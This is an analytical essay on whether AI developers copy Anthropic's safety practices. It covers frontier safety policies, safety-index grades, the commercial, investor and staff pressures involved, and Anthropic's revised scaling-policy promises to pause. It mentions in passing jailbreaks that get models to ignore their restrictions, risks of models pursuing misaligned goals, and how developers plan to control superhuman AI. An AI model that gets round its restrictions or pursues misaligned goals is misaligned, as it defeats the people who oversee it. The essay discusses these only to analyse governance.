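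A reluctant company will give in to pressure to adopt a safety practice if the damage to its reputation from refusing would outweigh the cost of the practice. Pressure should work best on cheap practices that outsiders can see. It also gives a company a reason to adopt the cheapest version that outsiders will accept.

### From one policy to twelve

Amodei's best example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. It was the first frontier safety policy, meaning a developer's published rules that tie dangerous capability levels to required safeguards. Anthropic based its levels on the ones laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Amodei said at CFR that a level 3 model could let an unskilled person do things with biological weapons that would otherwise take something like a PhD in virology, which could raise the number of people able to do such damage from tens of thousands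 to tens of millions. Before releasing such a model, Anthropic has to make it refuse dangerous requests and protect it better against theft.

Amodei was right that Anthropic went first, but most of the other companies took much longer to follow than he claimed. He told the same audience that they "all followed suit" within a few months. OpenAI did, publishing the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, eight months after Anthropic's policy. Four days later, a government summit on AI opened in Seoul, where 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to assess their models for severe risks and to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) notes that only Anthropic, OpenAI and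 Google DeepMind already had detailed policies. Meta published one in February 2025, 17 months after Anthropic, and xAI published a draft the same month.

Twenty companies have now joined the commitments, four of them since Seoul. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted 12 published policies in December 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had published nothing, including the French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai. The other two signatories were IBM, which had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, whose framework covered AI that runs on its devices. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a rating of nine developers by outside experts, found that Mistral and Z.ai still had no framework two years after Seoul.

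### What the policies share

METR's 2025 comparison checks the 12 policies for nine elements.

| Element | Policies that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 |
| Plans to update the policy | 12 |
| Protection of model weights against theft | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| A timetable for testing | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
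| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

The three elements in every policy require little of a company. Developers already put some safeguards on their products, and METR counts even an intention to set up oversight or revise the policy. Protecting the weights can be expensive, but it protects the company's most valuable property. The elements at the bottom of the table can delay a product or make it look more dangerous. Even so, two-thirds of the policies include conditions for halting development, which is more than one would expect if companies acted purely out of self-interest.

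The table shows whether an element is present, not how firmly the company has committed to it. xAI's policy, for example, outlines thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize".

The policies also differ in which dangers they cover. Most include biological weapons and cyberattacks, but only half include AI that automates AI research. Cohere's policy focuses on malicious software, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs, so it resembles the others mainly in name.

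### Did Anthropic cause the spread?

Anthropic was the first company to publish a policy of this kind, but METR says it introduced the concept in 2023. METR also writes example frameworks and offers to help developers with their own, according to its *Published company policies*. The group that became METR had tested both OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for dangerous abilities in early 2023, before either company had a policy. Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies may therefore be alike because both companies were talking to the same people. Anthropic still showed that a competitive company could accept such rules, but if it hadn't, METR might have persuaded OpenAI to go first.

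Governments were also asking for these documents. Before the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies, including how they would scale up responsibly. OpenAI announced the team that would write its framework that October, a few days before the summit.

The effect of the Seoul deadline is easier to see. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published safety policies in the first half of February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit. That timing would be unlikely if each company had independently decided to copy Anthropic. Anthropic may still have influenced them indirectly, because governments could ask for something that three companies had already shown to be possible. If so, Meta and xAI followed Anthropic's example because governments set a deadline, rather than because they were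 embarrassed to look worse than a rival.

The law has since given developers a reason to have a safety policy. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and the EU's code of practice asks signatories to define measurable levels of risk. The Future of Life Institute links the latest policy updates to approaching compliance deadlines in Europe and the United States. If a company publishes or improves a policy now, that is therefore weak evidence that the company is copying a rival.

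Developers might also have written similar policies because they faced similar dangers. A company whose tests show that its model can help with biological weapons has reason to set a limit even if no rival has done so.

Shared distinctive wording can indicate copying, because companies are unlikely to invent it independently. The most distinctive feature of Anthropic's policy was its numbered AI safety levels, which OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not adopt. OpenAI classifies capabilities as "high" or "critical", and Google DeepMind defines "Critical Capability Levels". Microsoft's policy uses a scale from low to critical that resembles OpenAI's, and Amazon's "Critical Capability Thresholds" sound like Google DeepMind's. This wording suggests that the later companies may have borrowed as much from Anthropic's followers as from Anthropic.

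One passage looks more like direct copying. Anthropic sets a threshold at the point where a model can help people with "basic technical backgrounds" make weapons, and OpenAI's current framework uses nearly the same phrase. But both companies consult biosecurity experts, who could have suggested the phrase to each.

OpenAI's framework is the most plausible case of direct influence, but this can't be confirmed without internal documents or testimony from the company. The framework appeared three months after Anthropic's and before the Seoul commitments, and no law required it. The case for Google DeepMind is weaker, and the Seoul summit better explains the frameworks from Meta and xAI. Rivals sometimes match Anthropic openly, as Altman did in September 2026 when he promised that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with access like an employee's.

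### Constitutions, system cards and interpretability

In May 2023 Anthropic published the constitution it uses to train Claude, and OpenAI published its Model Spec a year later. The two documents do a similar job, but OpenAI's is organised around whose instructions take priority, while Anthropic's latest version, from January 2026, relies more on good values and judgment. Anthropic plausibly influenced OpenAI, though the Model Spec's format suggests that OpenAI didn't simply copy. Anthropic's 58 original principles themselves drew on the rules Google DeepMind had written for Sparrow, an earlier chatbot, as well as on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service.

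OpenAI releases the Model Spec under a licence that lets anyone reuse it, so a competitor could start from it for free. The Future of Life Institute found no detailed specification from any of the other seven developers it rated, although Meta had promised one. Writing such a document costs almost nothing compared with training a model, so low cost is evidently not enough to make a practice spread. Developers may be reluctant to publish a specification because it also lets outsiders catch a model breaking its own rules.

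System cards, the reports on tests and known faults that developers publish with a new model, spread from Anthropic's rivals to Anthropic. A group that included several Google researchers proposed a shorter version, the model card, in 2018, and OpenAI published a long system card with GPT-4 in March 2023. Anthropic now publishes very detailed ones. An OpenAI spokesperson told Big Technology that the company's decisions on partnerships, model releases and funding had become standard across the industry, "including at Anthropic". That claim serves OpenAI's interests, just as Amodei's serves Anthropic's. Amodei himself told the CFR audience that other companies sometimes do something great and Anthropic follows.

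Interpretability is a better example of attraction. The idea was older than Anthropic, but Anthropic published its findings and kept a team on the subject for about four years in which, according to Amodei, the work had no commercial value. In October 2023 it described using sparse autoencoders, which separate the tangled signals inside a model into concepts people can recognise. The following year, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published work applying the technique to their own models. No law or summit had called for this work. However, researchers outside these companies had published a similar approach a few weeks before Anthropic did, so OpenAI and Google DeepMind could have learned it from those researchers instead.

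Anthropic made interpretability research easy to copy by publishing its methods. Researchers enjoy the work, and it can help a company understand and improve its products. OpenAI and Google DeepMind could do it without delaying a model.

### How good the copies are

The Future of Life Institute's index uses evidence on 37 indicators, collected up to 3 June 2026. A panel of seven experts graded the companies in six areas against absolute standards, and the institute averaged the grades. To grade safety frameworks, the panel used criteria from SaferAI, a non-profit that also rates the frameworks itself.

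Anthropic came first with a C+, or 2.66 on a scale where an A is 4. OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) each got a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba got a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The grades for safety frameworks alone are shown here with the date of each developer's first version, so readers can compare the copies with the original.

| Developer | First version | Grade in 2026 | A weakness the reviewers found |
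|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | B- | Thresholds that are mostly not quantitative |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | C+ | Leaders can override the safety advisory group |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | C | No clear authority to make decisions, and no audit |
| Meta | February 2025 | C- | The board has no power over releases |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft) | D | No defined decision-maker or oversight body |

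Companies that published their frameworks earlier received higher grades. This may be because reluctant companies wait until pressure builds and then do the minimum, or because the early companies have had more time to improve their policies. Anthropic, for example, has published at least nine versions. xAI's D is only one step above the D- that Z.ai and Alibaba received without publishing a framework.

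A company may also have a good policy but not follow it. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers had finished their work only after a period of broad internal use, so they could not have prevented harm during that period. Reviewers thought OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not treat whistleblowers in line with their policies. Meta's policy scored reasonably well, for example, but the company was enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising it.

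The Future of Life Institute lists Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks as substantially implemented, and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress. Anthropic's status is based on its own survey answer. The institute acknowledges that it can't independently verify what companies tell it, and four of the nine companies, including xAI, did not answer the survey.

The institute isn't a neutral judge either, since it campaigns for tighter limits on AI. One of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement the institute organised, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. Mistral objected that the rating does not suit its way of developing AI, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral publishes models that anyone can download and modify, so it has less control over their later use than Anthropic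 has over the use of its own models.

If rivals were catching up with Anthropic, their safety grades should have moved closer to its own. In the 2024 edition, Anthropic got a C and the other five companies got D+ or lower, with Meta failing, according to a forum post that quotes the magazine IEEE Spectrum (*"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*). OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have narrowed the gap since then, but xAI has dropped from a pass to a fail. Of the eight companies in both the December 2025 and July 2026 editions, only Meta improved its overall grade, while four did worse.

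Small differences in these grades don't mean much. OpenAI missed another C+ by 0.02 points, and the institute had added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, which may have lowered some scores. A rise in grades would show that the companies had become more careful, but not that Anthropic was the reason.

Companies still score worst on existential safety, which covers how they plan to control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. In July no company, including Anthropic, got more than a D+. Fortune (2025) reported Ds and Fs across the board in the December edition. Anthropic may therefore have no credible plan for its rivals to copy.

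### Which practices spread

The practices that have spread furthest produce something a company can show, such as a policy, a system card or a list of safeguards. Many also help the company that adopts them, since security keeps competitors from stealing its models and safeguards keep embarrassing answers out of the news.

Practices that need more resources, or that give outsiders real power, have spread much less. The Future of Life Institute found that none of the nine companies had run human uplift trials on the flagship models it assessed. These trials compare how well people can carry out a dangerous task with and without the model's help, so they need volunteers, supervision and time. Almost no company had a genuinely independent review of its safety tests. Reviewers criticised Anthropic for this too, and ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because it tested for more dangers and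 worked with a wider range of outside testers. Anthropic had not set much of an example on these practices.

A company could lose its lead by promising to stop development. Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened such promises.

Companies can also copy one another in becoming less cautious. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed earlier bans on military uses of their models between 2024 and 2026, and it describes Anthropic as an early mover in national security work. As with safety policies, the timing doesn't prove that the companies copied one another. But if a respected company's safety policy can make rivals look bad for refusing to publish one, its military contracts can also make theirs look more acceptable.

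### The seat belt

Volvo is a common example of a company that gave a safety invention to its competitors. In 1959 it began fitting a three-point seat belt designed by its engineer Nils Bohlin, and it let other carmakers use the design for free. Carmakers could copy the belt more easily than an AI developer can copy Anthropic's safety work, because they needed only webbing, a buckle and anchor points.

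Still, American carmakers generally did not fit shoulder belts until federal rules required them in the front of new cars from 1968. Many of the early ones were separate from the lap belt, and combined belts like Volvo's became standard only in the 1970s. Getting people to wear belts then took separate laws. The Australian state of Victoria made wearing them compulsory in 1970, but no American state did so until New York in 1984. About one in seven Americans in the front seat wore a belt at that time, compared with about nine in ten now.

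Most of the frontier developers have got as far as fitting the belt. They have written policies, and the question is whether they will follow them when it is inconvenient. Volvo's example made it easier for governments to require belts, because a working design was already on sale and any manufacturer could use it. Anthropic's policy may have helped governments in the same way before Seoul. (Volvo's share of the credit is also debatable, since two Americans had patented a different three-point belt in 1955.)

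AI developers have less reason than carmakers to adopt a safety practice voluntarily. A seat belt protects the person who buys the car and doesn't make the car slower, whereas a pause in training delays the developer's product and mostly protects people who aren't customers.

It is also much easier to show that a seat belt works than that a frontier safety policy does. In 1967 Bohlin published a study of 28,000 accidents in Sweden, in which people without belts had died even at low speeds but nobody wearing one had died below 60 miles an hour. Developers have no comparable figures for their safety policies, which mostly concern disasters that have not happened. A government that wanted to require the best policy would have to choose it without such evidence.

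## What customers, investors and staff reward

Some of what AI developers call safety protects the customer. A model that follows instructions and keeps secrets is worth more to the company paying for it, so building one can help a developer compete. Investors and employees can also reward or punish caution, because every developer needs money and researchers.

### Why a business might pay for a careful model

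A bank loses money if the AI model that answers its customers invents a balance, ignores an instruction or reveals somebody else's account. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, reports that Anthropic has benefited from businesses' worries about such failures. Amodei told him that "businesses value trust and reliability", and that the company had found "synergies" between safety research and making models that appeal to them. An executive at the business software company Salesforce said customers in finance and health care had pushed it towards Anthropic because they felt Anthropic's model was more secure.

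Businesses have bought a great deal from Anthropic. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, an analysis of Anthropic's IPO prospectus, reports that revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* reports revenue of $16.96 billion for the third quarter alone. In the first nine months of 2026, the number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year grew from about 1,500 to 11,900.

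Anthropic also appears to have overtaken OpenAI among business buyers in 2025, though the size of its lead is unclear. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, published survey data that put Anthropic at about a third of the business market, OpenAI at 25% and Google at about 20%. OpenAI disputed the figures. The gap was smaller in data the two companies shared with their own investors that summer, in which Anthropic reported $3.1 billion from selling access to its models for use in other companies' software and OpenAI $2.9 billion.

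These figures show that businesses wanted Claude, but perhaps for reasons other than safety. Kahn himself thinks Claude won customers largely by performing better, above all at coding, where it had until recently led almost every public benchmark. Figma, a design software company, built many of its early AI features on OpenAI's models but chose Claude for a tool that turns typed instructions into working apps, because Claude's code impressed the company. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, switched to Claude for some work with spreadsheets and presentations. Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic, also sells Claude through the world's largest cloud service. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributes Anthropic's lead largely to its early focus on business customers.

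Buyers seem to have cared more about performance than safety in the third quarter of 2026, though the evidence is rough. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic struggled that quarter compared with OpenAI, because customers disliked several of its models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. Anthropic's revenue grew 47%, down from about 140% in the second quarter, even though OpenAI's July break-in might have led nervous customers to switch to Anthropic. Anthropic had also reported incidents in July, however, so customers who wanted a developer with a spotless record could not have found one by switching.

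Reliability is also part of performance, so the two explanations are hard to separate. Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's business in the Americas, told Kahn that many customers prefer Claude because they trust it to work. They want to know whether it makes things up and whether it does what they asked. A buyer can care about both without having an opinion on the dangers of AI. A customer who chose the safer model even though it did the job less well would be better evidence that safety itself sells. The Salesforce customers come closest, but Kahn doesn't report that they had to accept worse performance.

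### Safety that the buyer does not feel

Customers will pay to avoid errors and leaks, but they have much less reason to pay for a model that is less likely to help a stranger make a weapon. The July break-in, for example, harmed Hugging Face and other services, but a company that used OpenAI's models to summarise documents could carry on as before.

A safeguard that customers pay for to protect themselves sometimes also protects the public. Anthropic uses separate AI models to screen prompts and answers for jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to ignore its restrictions. A model that resists jailbreaks is less likely to reveal a client's secrets or explain how to make a biological weapon.

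But customers and the public do not always want the same thing. A security firm may prefer a model with fewer restrictions. The money a developer spends on keeping unreleased models inside their test environments does not give customers a better product. Competition can also lead developers to weaken safeguards that customers find irritating. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, asks whether American developers will reconsider some of their guardrails as they face open Chinese models that are likely to answer anything.

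Even safety that customers want is hard to sell if they can't check it before they buy. Suppose a bank would pay an extra $100,000 a year for a model that leaks less data, and the extra care costs the developer $60,000. If the bank could tell which model was safer, it would buy that one and both sides would gain. But every developer claims to be careful. If the bank thinks only half of them are telling the truth, it will pay about $50,000 extra at most. The careful developer would lose $10,000 on the extra care, while a careless one could make the same claim and keep all $50,000. Economists call this a lemons problem, after used cars whose faults only the seller knows.

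Customers soon notice common faults, such as code that doesn't run, but rare ones are much harder to detect. To be 95% confident that a model leaks data in fewer than one in 10,000 tasks, a customer would have to watch it complete about 30,000 tasks without a leak. Independent tests help, and Kahn says public safety benchmarks support the belief that Claude is more secure. But a benchmark with a few thousand prompts can't measure failures much rarer than one in a thousand, and the worst failures may be far rarer than that.

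A developer that wants to protect people who aren't its customers will usually have to bear the cost itself, as Anthropic did when it ended access from China. If that decision cost $300 million, the low end of what Amodei has described, the loss would have equalled about 6.5% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, but less than 2% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Amodei says withholding Mythos was costly too. These decisions show that Anthropic will give up some income, but it made them while its revenue was growing very quickly, so they are weaker evidence of what it would do if revenue were falling.

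### Investors and the computing bill

Anthropic has promised to buy large amounts of computing power years in advance. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper about who has the authority to stop an AI developer, cites an estimate of up to $517 billion in deals over the 11 months to August 2026. The paper says this capital "bets on speed" and will prevent the companies from slowing down.

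Later figures are higher. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) found at least $475 billion in cloud purchases in the October prospectus, or as much as $750 billion including leased chips. In November, The Standard reported that an amended filing listed about $895 billion in commitments. The totals differ partly because they include different things and partly because of new information.

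Anthropic could avoid part of this spending. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic could not cancel, or would owe regardless of use, about 80% of an earlier total of $518 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. Muppidi and Hirsch write in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* that Anthropic can cancel one deal with SpaceX from 2027 with 90 days' notice, but a $110 billion deal with Amazon lasts until 2036.

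Anthropic's customers have made much weaker promises in return. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Five customers provided roughly a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of the year. Anthropic has been trying to move businesses onto fixed multi-year contracts by offering lower prices.

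Losing customers costs a developer more when its bills are fixed. Suppose a developer takes in $10 million a month and spends $8 million on computing, with no other costs. It slows down, some customers leave, and its revenue falls to $7 million. If it can reduce its computing bill to $5 million, it will still make $2 million a month. If it has promised to pay the full $8 million, it will lose $1 million a month.

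A short pause in training might cost less than this example suggests. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at most 27% of its computing bill in the first half of 2026 on serving paying customers, and at least 66% on training, research and internal use. Anthropic says customers have consistently wanted more computing power than it had. If it stopped a training run, it could probably sell some of the freed capacity, so its income might even rise for a while. The danger would come later, if rivals released better models and customers moved to them. Fixed commitments therefore discourage a long slowdown much more than a short one.

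The commitments also make it harder for Anthropic to slow down later. About $70 billion of them fall within the year after September 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic could pay that from savings, since it had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June and expected another $79 billion from its share sale. But it expects to incur about $378 billion more by the end of 2030, an average of about $116 billion a year. Unless revenue has grown a lot by then, Anthropic will have much less room to slow down just as its models may be becoming most dangerous. Anthropic told investors in the prospectus that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

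Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* reports that the company raised a record $81.3 billion and ended the day worth about $1.75 trillion. Amodei used the occasion to promise that Anthropic would pace the training and release of its models for as long as it took to be confident they were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, in a message reported by Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

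Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus is less reassuring. He thinks Anthropic is telling investors that it will admit embedded evaluators on its own, but will slow down more generally only if the whole industry does. He also takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to develop better AI. Amodei's promise fits this reading best if he meant that Anthropic would delay a particular model it thought unsafe, rather than slow down overall. People who bought the shares could reasonably have expected the company to keep racing its rivals.

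Public shareholders can't simply vote for a faster pace, because the founders together control 50.1% of the votes on most ordinary matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). But shareholders can sell, and a lower share price would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and to pay its staff in shares. Some investors' views had already shifted quickly before the listing. The Standard reported that some had lowered their valuation of the company from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion after it disclosed financial details at an investor event.

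Investors have some financial reasons to want safe AI. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that a serious incident at any frontier developer could lead to a public backlash and new regulation that would hurt the company. Its shareholders would therefore benefit if its rivals became safer, which gives Anthropic a commercial reason to share what it learns about safety. An investor that owns part of several developers has even more reason to care about accidents across the industry, and less reason to care which company wins. But the largest such investors include Nvidia, which also makes money by selling chips to all the competing developers.

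The incentive is still weaker than the danger warrants, because a shareholder can lose no more than the value of the shares, however much damage a model does to other people. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the prospectus contains little about the risks to everybody else. A prospectus is largely meant to describe the risks to investors, but this means that investors are pricing the danger to Anthropic and not the harm it could do to others.

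### Researchers who can walk out

Few people know how to train a frontier model, and rivals will gladly hire those who do. A researcher who leaves takes knowledge that the company may need months to replace. In September 2026, Anthropic had about 5,300 employees and more than $6.6 million in annual revenue per employee, so it can afford to spend money on keeping them. Its prospectus lists failure to retain key staff as a risk.

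OpenAI's staff showed how powerful employees can be when they act together. After the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. But the employees were trying to restore him, not to slow AI development, and researchers with this much leverage won't necessarily use it for safety.

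A reputation for caution can help a developer recruit. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in early 2026 partly because of its reputation for safety. If enough researchers made the same choice, rivals would have to become more careful to keep their staff. However, Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Anthropic's reputation for safety therefore helped it hire someone to make its models more capable.

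On 8 September 2026, Coxon announced that he had resigned. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic, in a thread quoted by Indulge Express' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. He accused them of gambling with people's lives by racing to build superintelligence that could improve itself.

In the full thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* published in Turkish, he said that many people at OpenAI had not really grasped the danger, while people at Anthropic understood it but thought nobody else would behave responsibly and so felt they had to get there first. insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* reports that he considered Anthropic's safety efforts sincere. He had concluded that no company could responsibly build AI that surpassed humans unless governments intervened or the whole industry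 slowed down together.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who stayed at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports his reply that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Hubinger said the company was doing its best but was not on course to find one, and he put the chance that AI would kill everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published his call for the industry to slow down.

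There is no public evidence that Coxon's resignation changed Amodei's mind, though it may have affected when he published the essay or how urgent he made it sound. Coxon and Amodei both wanted American developers to coordinate, but Amodei had already signed a statement in July about giving the industry the option to buy time, and Anthropic and OpenAI had both paused some of their training over the summer.

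Coxon acknowledged that leaving would not slow the race on its own. The direct effect of a departure on Anthropic depends on the employee's job. If the company could not easily replace the person, losing a pretraining researcher would slow its capability work a little, whereas losing someone like Hubinger would slow its safety work. Either way, the company would have one fewer person willing to object from inside. If the employees most worried about safety are the most likely to leave, those who remain will tend to be more comfortable with the pace, and the next objection will carry less weight.

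Hubinger's reply suggests that Anthropic's staff can criticise the company in public without resigning. It also shows the limits of such criticism, because Anthropic continued to build more powerful models even as he said it had no plan. Employees have more leverage if they threaten to leave together unless the company meets a specific demand. Coxon seems to have meant something like this when he urged researchers at the leading developers to use the moment to insist on different conditions.

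The listing may make such a threat harder to organise. According to Gulf News, it made thousands of Anthropic's employees millionaires, and some of them can now afford to quit on principle. But employees are the people best placed to restrain Anthropic, and those who still own shares stand to lose money if the company slows down and its share price falls.

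## Whether a developer's own commitments hold under pressure

A developer that expects customers, investors and staff to push it to move faster can try to limit its own choices in advance. It can publicly promise to stop training if its safeguards aren't ready, or give someone other than its chief executive the power to stop it. Rivals that believed such a promise would have less reason to hurry, and governments could plan around it, but both will ignore a promise they expect the developer to break.

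There is reason to doubt a developer's promise to pause, because the developer gets the benefits at once and bears the losses later. Suppose the promise earns it 3 units of goodwill from recruits, customers and legislators. Two years later it has a dangerous model, and it would lose 10 units by pausing but only 4, in reputation, by breaking the promise. It will break the promise, and a rival that can foresee this will have ignored the promise from the start. For the promise to be believable, the loss from breaking it would have to exceed 10. A developer that wrote its own promise can also avoid most of the 4-unit loss by revising the text before it applies.

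A sincere developer can also fail to keep its commitments, because it doesn't know how much it is promising. In Gan's scenario, nobody could keep the monthly risk to about 1% and also delay each advance by no more than a year, unless safety research were at least 57% as productive as he estimates. A developer that promises to wait for adequate safeguards may have to wait two months or several years.

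### What Anthropic promised in 2023

When Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, it said its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models advanced faster than its safety procedures. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the sentence. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* still described the original as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Neither sentence makes an exception for competitors' actions.

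Anthropic could always revise the policy, however, and in a footnote to the October 2024 version it reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards. If Anthropic lowered its own, it would admit how high the overall risk was and press the American government to regulate.

The early policy did affect Anthropic's decisions. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with its level 3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. But eight days earlier it had narrowed the level 3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Anthropic said that few employees could manage such a theft, and that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards. This may well be right, but because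 the change came about a week before the standard applied, it is hard for outsiders to tell whether Anthropic was correcting the policy or making it easier to meet.

Anthropic's (2026) own log of changes records some smaller lapses. In October 2024 the company admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities. It judged the risk minimal and extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. The company deserves some credit for reporting lapses that nobody else was likely to find, but it was also the only judge of how much they mattered.

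On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research. Crossing it would have obliged the company to identify the most immediate risks of models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic also wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult", and two weeks later it replaced the policy that set the threshold.

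### The promise in version 3.0

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry ought to do. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic admits of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's recommendations for all developers differ most from its own commitments on AI that can automate AI research. It recommends that every developer of such AI make a strong argument that even malicious insiders could not use it to cause a catastrophe. That would probably require controls on the chief executive too. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, complete logs of critical development work, tests of Claude's behaviour, and reports reviewed by at least one outsider. It could carry out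 all of these substantial plans and still fall short of the standard it recommends.

Its promises to delay are now in an appendix about competitors, which covers three situations.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay development and release until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
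| It has strong evidence that every competitor at or near that level can make such an argument | To match or exceed their precautions, and to delay until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything |

Anthropic counts a model as "highly capable" if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because AI is doing the research. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the overall pace of progress has to rise, so a model does not qualify merely because progress would have been far slower without it.

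The condition about a lead will be hard to meet. Anthropic needs "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model", but competitors keep their unreleased models secret, and the top American developers are probably within about two months of each other. If Anthropic isn't sure, the promise doesn't apply. The policy also doesn't define how many months make a lead "significant", so the company decides when it has used up enough of its lead.

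The second promise depends on every relevant competitor taking strong precautions. If there were four competitors, and each independently had an 80% chance of doing so, there would be about a 41% chance that all four did. Anthropic has made no promise to delay in what may be the most likely case, in which several developers reach the threshold at about the same time and at least one of them is careless.

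It has since revised the policy four times and has listed no changes to these conditions. In April it clarified that it can still pause even when these conditions don't apply, and it says in the policy that it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. The policy doesn't specify when that would happen, so rivals can't tell from it when to expect a pause.

The new policy is stricter in one respect. Normally the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether Anthropic's precautions are adequate. But the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's management, must both approve any case for going ahead that depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway. When Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk high, it must also explain how it compares with its competitors and what it has done to get governments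 to act.

### Anthropic's reasons, and its critics

Anthropic's main reason for withdrawing the promise is that the danger depends on every developer. It argues that if one paused while the rest continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company acknowledged that "this situation has not yet arisen", which means it withdrew the promise before the promise had been tested.

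*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes another reason. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause, which gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare it. This could mislead the public about the risk. This seems to me the better of the two reasons, especially after the difficulty in February. But Anthropic could also have dealt with the problem by letting somebody else decide whether a model had crossed the threshold, and the new policy has the same weakness, because Anthropic decides whether its own lead is significant.

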